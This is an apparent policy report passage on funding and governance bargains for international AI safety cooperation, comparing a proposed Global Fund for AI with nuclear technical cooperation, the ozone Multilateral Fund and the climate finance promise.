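Some countries want a place in international AI safety bodies more than they want money. The network of safety institutes grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration, published by the UK government. When the network launched in November 2024, Kenya was the only member that was not a high-income country.

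Membership can build capacity if the stronger institutes share what they have. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers sharing test methods, software, research agendas, evaluation results and forecasts of cross-border risks. A new institute in Nairobi could run a British test without spending a year designing its own. The British and American institutes would benefit too, because their capacity is limited and partners could take on part of the work.

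The sharing has limits. A list of questions that reveal whether a model can help with a biological weapon is sensitive, so the UK might give Kenya the results but not the questions. Kenya would then know more about the danger but be no better able to measure it. Funding is also less secure than a seat. A partner that had counted on tools from the American centre would have had to look elsewhere by 2026.

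Countries need money as well as votes, because a delegate who can't afford the flight has no influence. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026), co-written by Costa Rica's science minister, calls for a trust fund to pay for participation, like the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It also proposes cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which a few countries would try out rules together and publish the results. The Digital Cooperation Fund is raising money to bring a limited number of people from developing countries to the Global Dialogue, but paying for travel alone would not give a small ministry the staff to prepare.

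### The nuclear bargain

Governments have tried three large bargains of this general kind, over nuclear technology, the ozone layer and the climate. The table compares the funding for each bargain with the proposed AI fund.

| Arrangement | Money per year | Who pays | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technical cooperation | About €90m in the early 2020s | Member states, voluntarily, against suggested shares | Roughly nine-tenths of the target or more in most recent years |
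| Ozone: Multilateral Fund | $322m on average, 2024–2026 budget | Rich members, on a fixed scale | Nearly all pledges paid over the first three decades |
| Climate finance promise | $100bn | Rich countries together, with no agreed shares | Met two years late |
| Proposed Global Fund for AI | $750m to $1.5bn, if it spends $3bn in two to four years | Whoever volunteers | No fund yet |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 members. Those without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise never to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

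The first half has held better than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. Technical cooperation probably explains little of this. €90 million spread over roughly 150 countries and territories is about €600,000 each. Pakistan also receives this help as a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it never joined the treaty and has nuclear weapons. Alliances, pressure from both superpowers, and the expense of a weapons programme must have mattered more.

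Neither side fully kept the bargain. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier states responded with export controls, then exempted India from them in 2008 even though it had stayed outside the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The recognised nuclear powers have cut their arsenals greatly since the 1980s but still keep thousands of warheads.

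The way members pay also favours safety over development. Inspections cost about €150 million a year, paid mainly from the agency's regular budget, to which every member must contribute. Technical cooperation depends on voluntary payments, and developing countries have long asked for more predictable funding. An AI agreement with compulsory fees for testing and a voluntary fund for access would repeat this arrangement, and Bangladesh or Nigeria could fairly object before signing.

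AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and seal. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A model's weights, however, can be copied without removing the original. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would also need to know what the chips were computing. Peaceful and dangerous uses of AI are also harder to separate, because the same model might help both a doctor and an attacker, whereas a hospital's radiotherapy machine cannot become a nuclear weapon.

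### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India stayed out at first, because safer chemicals would cost more and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990, members agreed on a Multilateral Fund with a three-year budget of $160 million and another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers.

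Several features made the bargain last. The fund pays the agreed extra cost of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory, so governments argue about specific expenses rather than justice in general. Seven rich and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee, and neither group can outvote the other. Developing countries also had about ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which gives countries a reason to join.

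The ozone treaty also says that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised finance. The UN climate convention has much the same clause, yet climate money arrived late, so the clause alone can't explain the difference. The ozone fund's fixed scale of contributions and much smaller bill are better explanations. The United States pays 22% of the ozone fund. The same share of $3 billion would be $660 million, a specific sum that Congress could approve or refuse. When contributions are voluntary, no country has a set share, so nobody can identify which one has fallen short.

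Compliance did slip seriously once. Scientists found that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising again since about 2013, and traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. China acted against illegal production, and emissions fell. The violation could be detected because the gas spreads through the air, where foreign instruments can measure it. A secret AI training run would be harder to identify, because every data centre gives off heat and uses electricity.

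Of the three precedents, the ozone fund is the closest to what an AI bargain needs. A few large private companies made most of the chemicals, much as a few companies now make frontier AI, and governments still regulated them. But the manufacturers could sell the substitutes at a profit, while a frontier company has less to gain from a slower release or an outside inspection. The protocol's members can tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement would need that ability even more, because frontier AI advances so quickly.

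The idea of extra cost is fairly easy to apply to testing. If a clinic's AI system costs $1 million and local safety tests add $100,000, an AI fund could pay the $100,000. Pacing is much harder to treat this way, because nobody can put a price on a better model that does not yet exist.

### The climate promise

In Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. By the OECD's count, they mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. The combined shortfall for 2020 and 2021 was about $27 billion.

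No country owed a particular share, so no individual country had broken its promise. Governments also disagreed about what to count. Loans made up more than two-thirds of the public money in 2022, and a loan is worth much less than its face value to a country that must repay it. The main way developing countries could still apply pressure was to refuse further cooperation, which would also have harmed them.

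AI makes generous accounting even easier. A company can give a ministry model credits worth $10 million at list price, even though serving the requests costs the company far less and might use computers that would otherwise be idle. Donors to an AI fund could avoid this dispute by agreeing early whether to count credits at list price or at cost, and whether to count loans at all.

A late payment matters more when a country has already accepted the rules. Suppose safety rules cost a country $20 million (an invented figure) and the fund promises it $33 million, its equal share of $3 billion. The country comes out ahead on average only if the chance of full payment is above about 61%. A cautious finance minister would ask for part of the money first, but a cautious donor would prefer to pay last. The usual solution is to pay in stages, with each side doing a little at a time. This suits testing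 capacity well because a country can hire and train evaluators gradually.

Private ownership adds a difficulty that none of the three precedents had in quite this form. The American government can promise tax money, and in June 2026 it showed that it could stop a company from serving foreigners. That does not show that it could make a company serve them for ten years. A promise of access would therefore need the company's signature as well as the government's.

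### Spending that serves both agendas

Some projects do not need a bargain, because donor and recipient want the same thing. A local evaluation centre can test a hospital system for accuracy and also look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Incident response teams and test questions in local languages are also useful to both agendas.

The Digital Cooperation Fund supports a set of safeguards for digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, with more than 250 good practices to prevent exclusion, surveillance and other harm. Nine countries are putting the safeguards into practice, 16 more have asked for help, and the project's funding target for 2026 is $4 million. A ministry that has learned to audit an identity system will find it easier to audit an AI system that decides who gets benefits, although the safeguards do not cover frontier models.

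These items cost much less than computing and electricity. If a regional evaluation centre with 20 staff cost $2 million a year, which is a guess, ten would cost $20 million a year, or between 1% and 3% of what the Global Fund would spend annually at its full target. Donors who can't agree on the Fund could pay for the centres separately.

Other spending serves only one of the two agendas. Secure laboratories reduce catastrophic risk by testing whether a frontier model can help make a pathogen, but they provide no service that Malawi can use. Connections for rural schools, general computing courses and subsidised chatbots help development but do very little about frontier risk. Both kinds of spending are worthwhile, and neither should be judged by what it contributes to the other agenda. But school connections should not be counted as safety spending, or pathogen tests as aid.

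Whether buying AI systems serves both priorities depends on the contract. A World Bank loan is purely development spending if a ministry uses it only to buy licences. It serves both if it also pays for tests in the country's main languages and requires the supplier to report serious incidents. Setting aside 3% of a $10 million purchase would provide $300,000, enough to pay several local evaluators for years in most low-income countries.
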